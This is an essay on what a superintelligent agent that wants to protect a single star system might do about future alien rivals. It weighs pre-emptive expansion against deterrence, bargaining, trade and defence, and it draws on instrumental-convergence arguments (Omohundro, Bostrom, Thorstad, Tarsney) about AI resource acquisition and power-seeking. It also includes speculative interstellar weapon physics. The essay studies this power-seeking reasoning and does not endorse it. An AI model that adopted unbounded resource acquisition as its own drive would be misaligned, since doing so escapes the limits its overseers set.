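# Deterrence, bargaining and trade at first contact as alternatives to expanding first

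## The choice facing an agent that wants to protect one place

Philosophers and computer scientists who write about superintelligence, meaning an agent far better than any human at planning and reaching its goals, often ask what such an agent would do with outer space. Much of this discussion concerns unlimited goals, such as making as many of some object as possible. An agent with such a goal has a clear reason to expand, since more matter and energy let it make more of the object. The question is harder for an agent with a local goal, which concerns only the state of one bounded place. Here that place is a single star system, the home system. The agent might want to preserve a living planet there, or to keep some arrangement of matter unchanged for billions of years. Events elsewhere matter to it only if they affect the home system.

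An agent that wants to protect one place still has a reason to prepare for other civilizations, because one may someday arrive. First contact is the moment when two civilizations can first affect each other, whether by signal, weapon or arrival. One way to prepare is pre-emptive expansion, which means claiming distant territory before meeting any rival in order to be safer when one appears. The agent could instead stay small and rely on defences that make an attack fail or leave the attacker worse off, a threat to retaliate, a negotiated border, or trade that makes it worth more as a partner than as a conquest. This comparison leaves out hiding, which is another possible strategy. Nobody has observed a first contact between spacefaring civilizations, so the evidence comes from game theory, the economics of conflict and physical estimates.

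### Why a limited goal can still call for more resources

The case for expansion starts from Omohundro's claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that any sufficiently advanced AI system can be expected to have certain tendencies, including acquiring resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". He gave the reasoning at more length in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Most goals need matter, energy and computation, and having more of these usually makes better outcomes possible. Most resources are in space, and whoever reaches a region first can use it for longer and keep others out, so an agent that wants resources also wants to arrive early.

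Omohundro's example is a robot that wants only to win chess games. It would harden itself against damage and spread copies of itself across different locations, since damage is usually local. Copies are less useful to an agent that wants to protect its home system, because that system exists in only one place, while a chess robot can play anywhere. Distant copies would help the agent rebuild or strike back, but they would not save the home system if an attack destroyed it.

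Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a superintelligence that cared only about its original home planet would still have reasons to harvest the cosmos. It could use the material to build computers that work out better ways of using the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. He also expected expansion to take fewer resources once an agent could make a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds, because the agent would need only one successful launch. Even a slight benefit would then justify expanding.

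The benefit can stay above zero for a very long time because the agent can never be completely certain that it has achieved its goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could count them again and again, and it would keep gathering resources for further checks as long as it had nothing better to do with them. Protecting a place works the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent faces a 1 per cent chance of losing its home system and that each doubling of its resources halves the chance. The first doubling removes half a percentage point of risk, and the tenth removes about one chance in 100,000. That last gain is tiny, but an agent that values nothing outside its home system has no other use for the extra resources.

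This argument assumes two things. The first is that the agent gives up nothing it cares about by expanding, which depends partly on the resources launches use and the likely date of contact. The second is that the agent is alone. Bostrom's case for unlimited resource acquisition concerns what he calls a singleton, a superintelligence without serious rivals, and he adds that strategic considerations complicate the case for an agent unsure whether other powerful agents exist. An agent preparing for first contact wants defences only because it has that uncertainty.

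### Why the argument may prove less than it seems to

Physics sets one limit. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, worked out how far away a colony can be and still send a signal home. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a light signal leaving today can never get beyond about 16.6 billion light-years, measuring distance as it stands now. Call this limit R<sub>max</sub>. A ship travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v of the limit in reaching a colony at distance R, and the colony's first signal home uses up another R. The farthest colony that can still report back therefore lies at

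R₁ = v · R<sub>max</sub> / (1 + v).

For ships close to the speed of light, R₁ is half the distance they could eventually reach, so seven eighths of the final volume lies beyond it. At about a quarter of light speed, half of the volume does. Olson concludes that expanding past R₁ brings no benefit at all to Bostrom's local agent. Territory beyond R₁ is also useless as a shield, because an attack from there could reach home only if it set out before the colony was founded, too early for the colony to stop it. The limit still leaves room for billions of light-years of useful expansion.

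A more basic objection is that resources being useful to an agent does not establish that the agent will go and get them. Thorstad (2026) makes this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which disputes the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that even an agent that does seek power may seek only a moderate amount. Both points also apply to an agent protecting one place, though the first has less force if that agent is assumed to care about only one thing. The second applies in full, because the fact that some more resources would make the home system safer does not establish whether the agent should claim ten nearby stars or a galaxy.

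Formal work gives a clearer picture of what an agent that wants to protect one place would want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents power as the range of outcomes, and of odds over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He finds some truth in the idea that most goals favour power. He also proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals in every case, because different goals call for different kinds of power. In one of his examples, an agent facing n possible outcomes must choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leave the rest equally likely, and the second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, an agent for which nine are perfect and one is a disaster gets an expected value of 1 from the first ability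 and about 0.92 from the second. An agent for which only one outcome is any good gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second.

An agent that wants to protect one place resembles an agent with a single disaster to avoid. If it already controls its home system, nearly all futures suit it equally well, and it mainly wants to prevent the few in which somebody takes or destroys its home. Acquiring territory is one of several ways to do that. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards options that leave less to chance, and a treaty or strong defences might do this as well as an empire. Tarsney expects the pull of power to be strongest for agents with a good chance of near-absolute control, and weaker for agents among many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. An agent in an apparently empty galaxy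 seems to be in the first position, but it may already have strong rivals it hasn't detected.

Some researchers who study extraterrestrial civilizations doubt that they normally expand. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, contrasts an "Empire-State", which spreads through space without limit, with a "City-State", which stays compact and perfects what it has, partly because communication delays, limited bandwidth and noise make a sprawling civilization inefficient. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of explanations for why nobody has seen aliens, relates this model to a proposal by Haqq-Misra and Baum that large-scale interstellar expansion is infeasible because sustaining it would take too many resources. These conjectures, offered partly as such explanations, show that an advanced civilization could coherently stay small, but not whether that would be safe.

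### What distance does to information, threats and promises

As far as anyone knows, no signal, ship or weapon can travel faster than light. Light takes a little over four years to reach the Sun from the nearest star, thousands of years or more from most stars in the Milky Way, and millions of years from other large galaxies. Every alternative to expansion has to work under these delays.

If a rival is 200 light-years away, the agent sees it as it was 200 years ago, and a question and its answer take 400 years. The agent may get much less warning of an attack. A fleet that leaves from d light-years away at a fraction v of light speed arrives d(1/v − 1) years after the light that shows its departure. A fleet travelling 200 light-years at half the speed of light gives the agent 200 years of warning. At 90 per cent of light speed it gives 22 years, and at 99 per cent it gives two.

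The same gap weakens a threat, since the agent's retaliation cannot reach the rival's home until at least 400 years after the rival's attack sets out. A rival that cares little about the distant future will give that punishment little weight, while one that plans over millions of years may hardly discount it at all. The problem is worse between galaxies. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers an aggressor that conquers an occupied galaxy. Neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to learn of the conquest and prepare a response, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than spend resources on punishing the aggressor. The science magazine Nautilus makes a similar point about a cosmic government, because a state keeps order only if its police and courts can act together in time. Both arguments count mainly against punishment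 by outsiders, since a victim that has prepared its own retaliation still faces the delay but doesn't have to settle who should respond.

Promises also require communication, and cosmic expansion limits how many signals distant galaxies can ever exchange. Olson estimates that the Milky Way and a settlement in NGC 300, a galaxy about 6 million light-years away, could exchange at most about 2,770 signals, one after another. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, the limit is about 70. There is no such limit within the Local Group, the galaxies that gravity holds together around the Milky Way, but signals there still take a long time to arrive.

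Civilizations that meet inside one galaxy may still have no rules in common. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, simulated civilizations appearing at random places and times in a ring of the Milky Way between roughly 20,000 and 33,000 light-years from its centre. He counted a newcomer as part of an older civilization's group only if the older one's signals reached it before it emerged. With civilizations lasting 100,000 years, even the most favourable setting, in which more than a thousand appeared within a few million years of one another, left about three separate groups. When their appearances were spread over some hundred million years, each civilization formed its own group in populations of up to 300. Forgan calls this a toy model. It ignores the motion of stars, cannot be used to estimate how many civilizations exist, and describes only the starting position,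 before groups meet and possibly reach agreements. Still, it suggests that the agent should expect to meet a stranger with whom it shares no treaty or custom, and to have to build any agreement from scratch.

Superintelligent agents might be better able to make credible commitments. Bostrom suggests that such an agent could make keeping its past commitments a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. But a rival 200 light-years away would receive proof only of the goals the agent had 200 years earlier.

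### Five quantities that bear on an attack

Whether a rival attacks depends on what it would gain and lose. Five quantities cover most of the arguments: defence spending, the retaliation loss, the trade gain, the fear premium and the cost ratio. The first four are fractions or multiples of the value that the rival places on the home system, which is set to 1, and the cost ratio is a plain number.

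| Quantity | Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending (D) | Resources the agent devotes to defence | How much has the agent put into stopping an attack? |
| Cost ratio (k) | What an attacker must spend to overcome each unit of defence | Does the technology favour the defender or the attacker? |
| Retaliation loss (ρ) | The loss a rival expects from retaliation if it attacks | How much would the attack hurt the rival afterwards? |
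| Trade gain (τ) | What a rival would forgo by destroying a trading partner | What is the agent worth to the rival alive? |
| Fear premium (σ) | The extra value a rival sees in eliminating an agent that might be dangerous later | How much does the rival fear what the agent could become? |

If the agent spends 0.1 on defence and the cost ratio is 4, an attacker has to spend 0.4 to break through. If the ratio is one half, 0.05 is enough. The retaliation loss, ρ, already includes the rival's doubts about retaliation, so a one-in-ten chance of losing something worth three home systems makes ρ equal to 0.3. The five quantities in the table can be combined in a single inequality, but each raises a separate factual question. The table rightly omits the value the agent places on its home, because however much the agent cares, a rival faces only the defences the agent can build with the resources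 of one star system.

The first four quantities matter against any rival, but the fear premium depends on how the rival sees the agent. Bostrom notes in passing that to a superintelligence human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources", and a rival could see the agent either way. A rival that wants only resources has a fear premium of zero. It values the home system for its matter and energy, and an empty system nearby may be a substitute. It will leave the agent alone once conquest would use more resources than it would gain, and a border or a trade agreement can give it part of what it wants without a fight.

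A rival that fears the agent may want only safety and have no use for the home system. It therefore need not capture anything intact, and an empty system elsewhere is no substitute. The alternatives to expansion can work against the agent in this case. A force able to retaliate raises ρ, but it may also raise σ because the rival fears such forces. Trade can make the agent richer and therefore more dangerous, and a border settles where the agent stops today but not what it will be able to do in a million years. Pre-emptive expansion has the same defect on a larger scale, since the territory that supports stronger defences also makes the agent look like a greater threat. Two civilizations with purely local goals would want nothing that belonged to the other, so fear would be the only reason for either to attack.

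## What claiming territory first costs and what it buys

Every alternative to expanding first has to compete with an option that, by the best-known estimate, would take very little energy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates that a civilization able to use all of a star's light would need at most six hours of it to send self-copying probes to every galaxy that a probe leaving today could still reach. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show how puzzling the empty sky is, because if such a project is easy, aliens from millions of other galaxies have had time to get here.

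### The price of a launch

To supply power for the plan, machines first take apart Mercury and turn half of its mass into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and power plants that orbits the Sun and catches its light. The work starts from one square kilometre of solar panels, and each batch of mirrors powers the digging for the next. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the power plants are one-third efficient, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off the planet, and that each batch takes five years to process. On those assumptions, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* objects that the estimate leaves out refining and infrastructure. This is only partly right, because the calculation assigns nine tenths of the energy to reprocessing and losses. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten,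 the work would take only about three centuries.

Launchers in the home system, such as electromagnetic guns, then fire the probes, which carry fuel only for slowing down at their destination. The payload is a replicator, which lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg put its mass at 30 grams by analogy with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure. Their upper bound of 500 tonnes comes from a cautious 1980 design. The swarm would have to devote its whole output to the launches for far longer if each replicator weighed 500 tonnes than if it weighed 30 grams.

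| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Swarm output, 30-gram replicator | Swarm output, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None (cosmic expansion slows the probe) | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

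The 30-gram fleets end up with between about 10<sup>29</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules of energy. The last column counts only energy, which understates what fission would require. A fission rocket able to stop a 500-tonne replicator would weigh over half a billion tonnes at launch, nearly all of it uranium, and the full fleet would use some 40,000 times the uranium that Armstrong and Sandberg estimate for Mercury. They name rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as their weakest assumptions. At 99 per cent of light speed a dust grain can destroy a probe, so they send 40 to each galaxy. With ten times as much dust, their formula would call for hundreds of trillions.

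Most of this hardly applies to an agent with a local goal, which has no use for billions of galaxies. Olson showed that no signal from the farthest ones could ever reach home. An agent that wants only the stars within 400 light-years of home would have roughly a million to reach, if the region resembles the Sun's. Sending two of the heavy fusion probes to each would take about 15 years of the swarm's output. Spending 1 per cent of the star's output on defending its home would use the same amount in 1,500 years.

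The swarm itself could be a bigger problem, since an agent that wants to keep its home system intact may not want to dismantle one of the planets. It could instead launch a single probe and build the swarm around another star. One of the light fusion probes carries about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in an hour and a half.

### When a rival might arrive, and how large it would be

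*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the most explicit estimate of the time until contact. It models civilizations that appear at random places, expand in all directions at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop where they meet.

Three parameters determine the pattern of expansion. The first is the exponent n in t<sup>n</sup>, which describes how the chance that an expanding civilization has appeared in a given region grows with time t after the Big Bang. The chance grows this way because evolution must complete several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet lasts. Hanson and colleagues use the timing of events in Earth's history to estimate n, with 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. The second parameter is a timescale, which they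 estimate by assuming that humanity's date is typical of when such civilizations start. The third is the speed of expansion. If frontiers moved slowly, their light would reach us long before they did, and we would probably see large alien regions in the sky. We see none, so they conclude that expanding civilizations travel at more than half the speed of light.

They estimate that humanity's descendants, if they expand too, would meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With n at 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the meeting comes between about 490 million and 2.2 billion years from now in the middle half of their simulated cases, and within 19 million years in one case in a hundred. With n at 12 and expansion at three quarters of light speed, the middle half falls between 190 and 880 million years. Each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30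 million galaxies. Using their average of 100 million stars per galaxy, an agent with one star would face a rival with at least ten trillion.

These dates are for when two expanding frontiers meet. Frontiers expanding at the same speed meet halfway, so an agent that stayed at home would wait about twice as long for the rival's frontier to reach it. Pre-emptive expansion makes first contact happen earlier and farther from home.

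Hanson and colleagues assume much of the behaviour in their model. They defend steady expansion by noting that species, cultures and organizations on Earth tend to spread into empty territory when they can, though they concede that such tendencies are "hardly iron laws of nature". Their argument needs only a few expanders, because those few would take most of the space. They assume nothing about what happens after two civilizations meet, and allow that the two might fight or keep a peaceful border. For simplicity, their pictures show frontiers stopping when they meet, but this isn't evidence that real frontiers would stop.

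The estimates also have critics. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes that evolution was more likely to produce beings like humans than the hard-steps model implies, but doesn't claim to have refuted the hard steps. Fewer hard steps would mean a lower n and, in the model, later contact. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expansion is easy to see. If machines spread quietly, an empty sky is much weaker evidence about whether anyone is expanding. That undermines the estimate of speed more than the contact date, which doesn't depend on speed in the model. But the date still depends on the assumption that humans would have noticed if they already lived inside someone's territory, and a quiet expander could be far closer than the model allows.

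### What territory would do for one star system

Distant outposts add warning time only against fleets too dark to see from home. If a rival's launch is bright enough to see from home, its light arrives at least as soon as any message from an outpost. An outpost that noticed a dark fleet passing 400 light-years from home would give 44 years of warning if the fleet flew at 90 per cent of light speed.

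A buffer has a similar weakness. Space is mostly empty, so a rival's fleet can head for the agent's home system without stopping at the stars along the way. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a probe needs no more fuel to reach a far galaxy than a near one, only more time to coast. Coasting makes expansion easy, but it also lets an attacker fly past the outer colonies, so a buffer protects the home system only if the colonies can intercept what passes between them. It is also unclear whether the colonies could hold their own stars.

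Spare copies of the agent would not save its home system, so industrial capacity is more useful. A colony 400 light-years away could not help in a sudden attack, but the agent may have hundreds of millions of years to prepare, and over that time the distance hardly matters. Colonies could build defences and ship them home long before anyone arrives. This is the strongest reason for an agent with a local goal to seek distant resources, which might also improve its position in a bargain.

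Claiming territory also keeps it from rivals. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilizations that would all be happy to leave the universe empty, but each fears that another will take it and use its resources against them. Because launching takes so few resources, they argue, each does best to claim the universe first and leave it unused under quiet "police" probes. An agent protecting one place could hold the nearest stars to deny a rival its best bases, since a fleet leaving from 10 light-years away at 90 per cent of light speed gives about one year's warning. To weaken a rival noticeably by denying it resources, the agent would have to claim whole galaxies, because a million stars would make little difference to an opponent with ten trillion.

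### What it costs once the probes have left

Suppose an agent that stays small has a 10 per cent chance of losing its home system over the next billion years, and that holding the million nearest stars would cut this to 5 per cent. Both numbers are invented to give a sense of scale. Since launching takes almost no resources, staying small is better only if expanding adds at least five percentage points of risk to the home system in other ways, or uses up something else the agent cares about.

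Upkeep is probably a small part of the resources needed to claim territory first. A colony gets its energy from its own star, and Armstrong and Sandberg think police probes with good backups could last indefinitely. Upkeep would matter only if the home civilization had to keep supplying colonies that produced less than they used.

Losing control of the colonies is much more serious. Hanson discusses this problem in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The post also speculates about aliens behind UFO sightings, but its argument about colonies doesn't depend on them. A central government can't approve decisions made light-years away, and distant colonists can't share in governing without slowing everything down. If one group of descendants escapes control and expands, it can undo all the successful control elsewhere, and this danger grows with the number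 of colonies and the distance between them. Hanson expects rulers who value central control to ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limit. He thinks a ban would put a civilization at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expander, but that its rulers may care little about a threat perhaps a billion years away. An agent built to protect one place for billions of years would give that threat more weight.

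For that agent, a colony that drifts from the original goal is a new rival nearby, with the agent's own technology and a good knowledge of its defences. If each of a million colonies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of attacking home, at least one would probably do so. In the example, expansion would be worthwhile only if each colony's chance of attacking over the whole billion years were below about one in 20 million, or one in two million if only a tenth of such attacks succeeded. Doubling the radius of the claimed region doubles the warning that its outer edge can provide, but multiplies by eight the number of colonies that might become rivals. Even with free launches, this favours claiming a modest region over a galaxy.

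The risk of drift depends partly on how many times the probes copy themselves. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) uses a toy model in which each generation keeps a fraction q of the previous one's quality, leaving q<sup>g</sup> after g generations, and copying collapses once quality falls below some critical level. Probes that hop between stars 5 light-years apart need 80 generations to get 400 light-years from home. If q is 0.99, their quality is then down to 45 per cent, while a colony founded directly from home is at 99 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg choose direct launches because hopping would take longer, but they also point out that their scheme might put as few as two steps between the original civilization and its farthest colony, which leaves little room for drift and makes the project easier to control from the centre.

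Short hops make supervision easier. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) proposes that each colony stay in touch with its parent over distances of about 100 light-years, which present-day radio technology could manage. A parent could then question its offspring every 200 years, compared with every 800 years for a home system questioning a colony 400 light-years away, but the parent may itself have drifted.

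Engineers could also guard against copying errors directly. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) recommends error-correcting codes and a built-in cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how often human cells divide. Safeguards may not work as intended, though. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) examines probes that mutate into predators of other probes. A kill code might weaken a mutant without disabling it. If designers link a probe's search for resources to its ability to recognize its own kind, one mutation could affect both and produce a predator that feeds only on the type it came from.

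Most of this literature tries to explain why nobody has seen alien probes, so it considers whether predators would stop the probes from spreading, and generally concludes that they wouldn't. Simulations in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) left large numbers of normal probes across the galaxy, and *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that predators starting on one side of the home system can never catch the wave moving out on the other. But the 2011 argument allows for predators that expand only back into space the probes have already crossed. That space includes the home system, so the argument does little to reassure an agent that cares about the centre.

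A colony could also drift from its founder's goals without any copying errors. An error-correcting code can keep the text of a goal intact for a billion years, but a colony able to hold off a superintelligent rival has to think for itself, and nothing guarantees that it will keep interpreting the text as its founder did. The agent could instead send simpler machines that only watch and report, which would be much less likely to turn on it but also much less useful in a war.

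The remaining concern is that expansion might alarm neighbours. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, raises the possibility that species which advertise themselves tend to get wiped out, but he offers this as one explanation for the quiet sky and gives no evidence that it happens. Armstrong and Sandberg also note that one side's "reasonable defensive measure" looks like an attack to the other, and take this as a reason for everyone to move first. In the example, alarm would have to add five percentage points to the chance of losing home to cancel the benefit of expansion. Some alarm would arise even if the agent never left home, because anyone who can launch ships at close to the speed of light can use them as weapons.

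### Waiting until a rival is in sight

If launches are cheap and quick to prepare, the agent doesn't have to choose between expanding now and never expanding. It could build its launchers and wait until it sees someone coming. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, suppose a rival starts out at distance D and spreads at a fraction v of the speed of light. By the time the first light from its expansion reaches the agent, the rival's frontier has covered vD, which leaves a gap of (1 − v)D. If the agent then expands at the same speed, the two meet in the middle of the gap, at a distance of

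(1 − v)D / 2

from home. For a rival that starts a billion light-years away and moves at three quarters of light speed, that is 125 million light-years. An agent that set out at the same moment as the rival would have got 500 million, but even the smaller figure is about a thousand times the width of the Milky Way. At 99 per cent of light speed the late starter still gets 5 million light-years. Until then it avoids the risk of drifting colonies and gives neighbours less to be alarmed about.

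Waiting only works against a rival the agent can see. Armstrong and Sandberg think that astronomers would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy, and that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Searches of other galaxies could help, and *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that they could, in principle, test the idea that expanding civilizations fill most of the universe. The agent could also send out sentries that can't copy themselves, which would remove the risk of runaway replication, but it would have to build every sentry itself. If the sentries also missed a quiet rival, the agent might first detect it 10 light-years away and have about a year to launch anything.

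## Whether a small home territory can be defended

An agent that first notices a rival 10 light-years away has to rely on the defences it has already built. How well they protect it depends mostly on k, the resources an attacker must spend to overcome each unit of resources spent on defence. If k is 100, an agent that spends a hundredth of what its home system is worth to the rival forces the rival to spend as much on an attack as it would gain. If k is one hundredth, the agent has to spend a hundred times what its home is worth to the rival to achieve the same effect, far more than one system could supply.

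No such war has happened, so nobody has measured k. The AI researcher Millidge (2025) makes one of the few detailed attempts to reason about it in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. He concludes that a prepared defender would spend far less energy than its attacker, which would put k well above 1, but he gives no number and warns that he isn't a physicist. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reaches the same conclusion in a 2026 video based on the essay.

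### A war between two galaxies

Millidge imagines a war between two civilizations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, a galaxy about 2.5 million light-years away. Each can use the energy of all the stars in its galaxy. They are about equally strong, both have invented everything useful that physics allows, and nothing travels faster than light. He considers lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

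To attack with lasers, a civilization would build power stations around its stars and point their beams at one target. Millidge puts the combined power at about 10<sup>35</sup> watts, roughly one per cent of a large galaxy's starlight, focused on a spot a few hundred kilometres across. Pulling the Earth apart takes about 10<sup>32</sup> joules, so the beam could do it in about a millisecond. (Millidge and Wiblin both mistakenly say microseconds.) The victim would get no warning, because no light from the attack could arrive before the beam itself.

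The difficulty is aiming. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there, so the attacker's information is five million years old when the beam arrives. That is good enough to hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but useless against a habitat that changes course at random. If the habitat changes its speed by one kilometre per second, it can be 17 light-years from its expected position after five million years. A beam spread over the region where the habitat might be would light it about a thousandth as brightly as the Sun lights the Earth.

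Relativistic projectiles, solid objects thrown at close to the speed of light, avoid this problem because they can carry sensors and small engines and pick their targets as they approach. They need no explosive, since at 90 per cent of light speed each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT. But because they are slower than light, a defender that saw one leave Andromeda at that speed would have more than 250,000 years to prepare. A defender that noticed it only at the edge of the Milky Way would still have decades or centuries.

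A defender can deflect a projectile instead of destroying it. Space is so empty that a slight push sideways will make it miss its target for good, as long as the defender's lasers also burn out its sensors or engines so that it can't steer back. Attackers would keep their projectiles cold and dark. Millidge expects a galaxy-wide network of telescopes and radar to find most of them anyway, though he accepts that this isn't guaranteed.

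Invasion fleets have the hardest task because they have to stop when they arrive. They must carry fuel for braking, and the attacker has to accelerate that fuel too. The braking exhaust points at the defender and shines for thousands of years. A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging against the thin gas in space, needs no fuel, but it also gives off radiation that a defender could see. The surviving ships then face an enemy whose whole industry is close by, while their own supplies are millions of light-years behind them.

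A sensible attacker would combine the weapons. It would launch its projectiles long before firing its lasers, so that everything arrived together, and then keep firing for millions of years without knowing whether the attack was working. Once the defences had worn down, it would send small self-replicating probes to hide in the wreckage and build weapons there. Millidge thinks this would use more resources than the attacker could hope to win, so even a civilization that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would make more by leaving its neighbour alone. He makes an exception for an attacker that hates the defender enough to disregard the resources used.

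His conclusion depends on the defender keeping its population and industry in billions of mobile habitats, each with its own hydrogen for fusion, and shifting their orbits at random every few thousand years. The defender also needs spare factories and sensors on obscure orbits, and it has to stay alert constantly. An attacker could cripple a young civilization that had gathered its industry around its stars. Dispersal already matters in Earth orbit, where Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards defence.

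### Checking the physics

An anonymous web page, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, lists nine physical objections to Millidge's essay, although it accepts that his conclusion is probably right. Its main complaint is about focusing. Light spreads as it travels, and a laser with a mirror of diameter D and light of wavelength λ makes a spot at distance L with a radius of

r = 1.22 λL / D.

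According to the page, Millidge's mirrors, which are thousands of kilometres wide, would have to measure 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> metres. The page's own formula gives about 10<sup>11</sup> metres, two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, for infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 300 kilometres in radius. Millidge's mirrors are therefore at least 10,000 times too small, but the page's figure is at least a thousand times too large. A swarm of power stations around a star could in principle be wide enough. Against a target 10 light-years away, a mirror of about 400 kilometres would be enough, so the objection does not rule out attacks from close neighbours.

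The page also points out that lasers spread across a galaxy can't work as a single instrument during a battle, since signals between them take thousands of years. That is correct, but separate lasers could fire on a timetable the attacker had fixed long before, which would be enough against a planet with a predictable orbit.

The page is more useful on the energy needed to deflect a projectile. It considers a million-tonne projectile, first seen one light-hour away, heading for a target 100 kilometres across, and estimates that deflecting it takes 10<sup>20</sup> joules. Accelerating the projectile to 90 per cent of light speed takes about 10<sup>26</sup> joules, a million times as much. But the page assumes the defender has 4,000 seconds. At that speed the projectile would hit about 400 seconds after the defender first saw it, and the defender's beam would take half of that time to reach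 it. The shorter time requires a stronger push, which reduces the defender's energy advantage to some tens of thousands to one.

This figure is still not k, because an attacker can save up energy for years and have all its projectiles arrive together. With the same numbers, a defender using the full output of a star like the Sun could push aside about 20 million projectiles in the 200 seconds available. An attacker could launch that many with two months of one star's output. If the target were a planet the size of the Earth, the defender would have to push each projectile about 64 times as hard, and an attacker could overwhelm the defence with one day of a star's output.

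A defender that sees the projectiles twice as far away can deflect four times as many, because it has twice as long to act and each one needs half the push. If it saw them at one light-year instead of one light-hour, the attacker would need more than 10 million years of a star's output to overwhelm the defence of the 100-kilometre target. This estimate ignores decoys, waste and projectiles that steer back on course, all of which help the attacker. Even so, it suggests that an agent staying at home should put sentries a light-year or more out before it builds more lasers.

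### Why one star system is the hard case

Millidge says that the defender's advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars, where attackers can aim lasers using information that is only years or centuries old and defenders get less warning of projectiles. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg similarly thinks that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others, because distance makes a target hard to hit, while around the Earth everything is close and lasers, missiles and debris are all dangerous. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* describes the dangers at close quarters, where a large enough hole in a colony's dome would kill thousands of people and the Earth's gravity would speed up any rock that an enemy threw at it.

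The home of an agent with a local goal is also a fixed target. Millidge warns that an attacker millions of light-years away could hit anything on a predictable path with complete surprise. A civilization can protect itself by dispersing through a galaxy, but a single star system offers far less room. A rival with Millidge's 10<sup>35</sup> watts wouldn't need to locate targets within the system. It could widen its beam to cover everything out to the orbit of Neptune, and the light would still be about a million times as strong as sunlight on Earth. A beam that wide is also much easier to focus.

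A rival that can use only one star is less dangerous to mobile habitats. If it spread the star's output over the whole disc inside the Earth's orbit, the light there would be only about four times as strong as normal sunlight, and a habitat whose position the rival didn't know could survive that. A planet is much more vulnerable because the rival knows where it will be. One star's output, focused on the Earth, would pull the planet apart in about a week and kill everything on its surface long before that.

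Moving the whole system does little to protect it from nearby rivals. Light exerts a small push, so an agent could slowly move its star by sending all of the starlight in one direction. This could move a star like the Sun almost a light-year in five million years, which would be enough to dodge a laser fired from Andromeda. But if a rival fired from 10 light-years away, its information would be only 20 years old when the laser arrived, and the star would have moved only about 130 kilometres in that time.

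The other option is a shield. Millidge thinks one could protect vital infrastructure that can't move, but only with some number of solar masses of material and a cooling system larger than the Earth's orbit. Vaporizing a kilogram of rock takes about 10 million joules, so a shield made from all the rock in Mercury would last a little over two hours under the full output of one star, unless it reflected nearly all of the light. For a planet under laser attack, k is therefore far below 1.

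Millidge and Wiblin both count the Earth's survival as evidence that no hostile civilization lives nearby. For the past few hundred million years, anyone with large enough telescopes could have seen that the planet has life, and nobody has destroyed it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if somebody had destroyed the Earth, there would be no people here to observe that.

### Moving or copying what the agent values

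How much of this applies depends on what the agent values. If it wants to preserve a living planet and doesn't mind where the planet is, it could change the planet's orbit at random. But changing the Earth's speed by one metre per second would require throwing off about a ten-thousandth of its mass at 10 kilometres per second. Twenty years later, the planet could be 600,000 kilometres from where the rival expected it. Yet a rival 10 light-years away could spread one star's output over that whole region and still deliver light 200,000 times as strong as sunlight.

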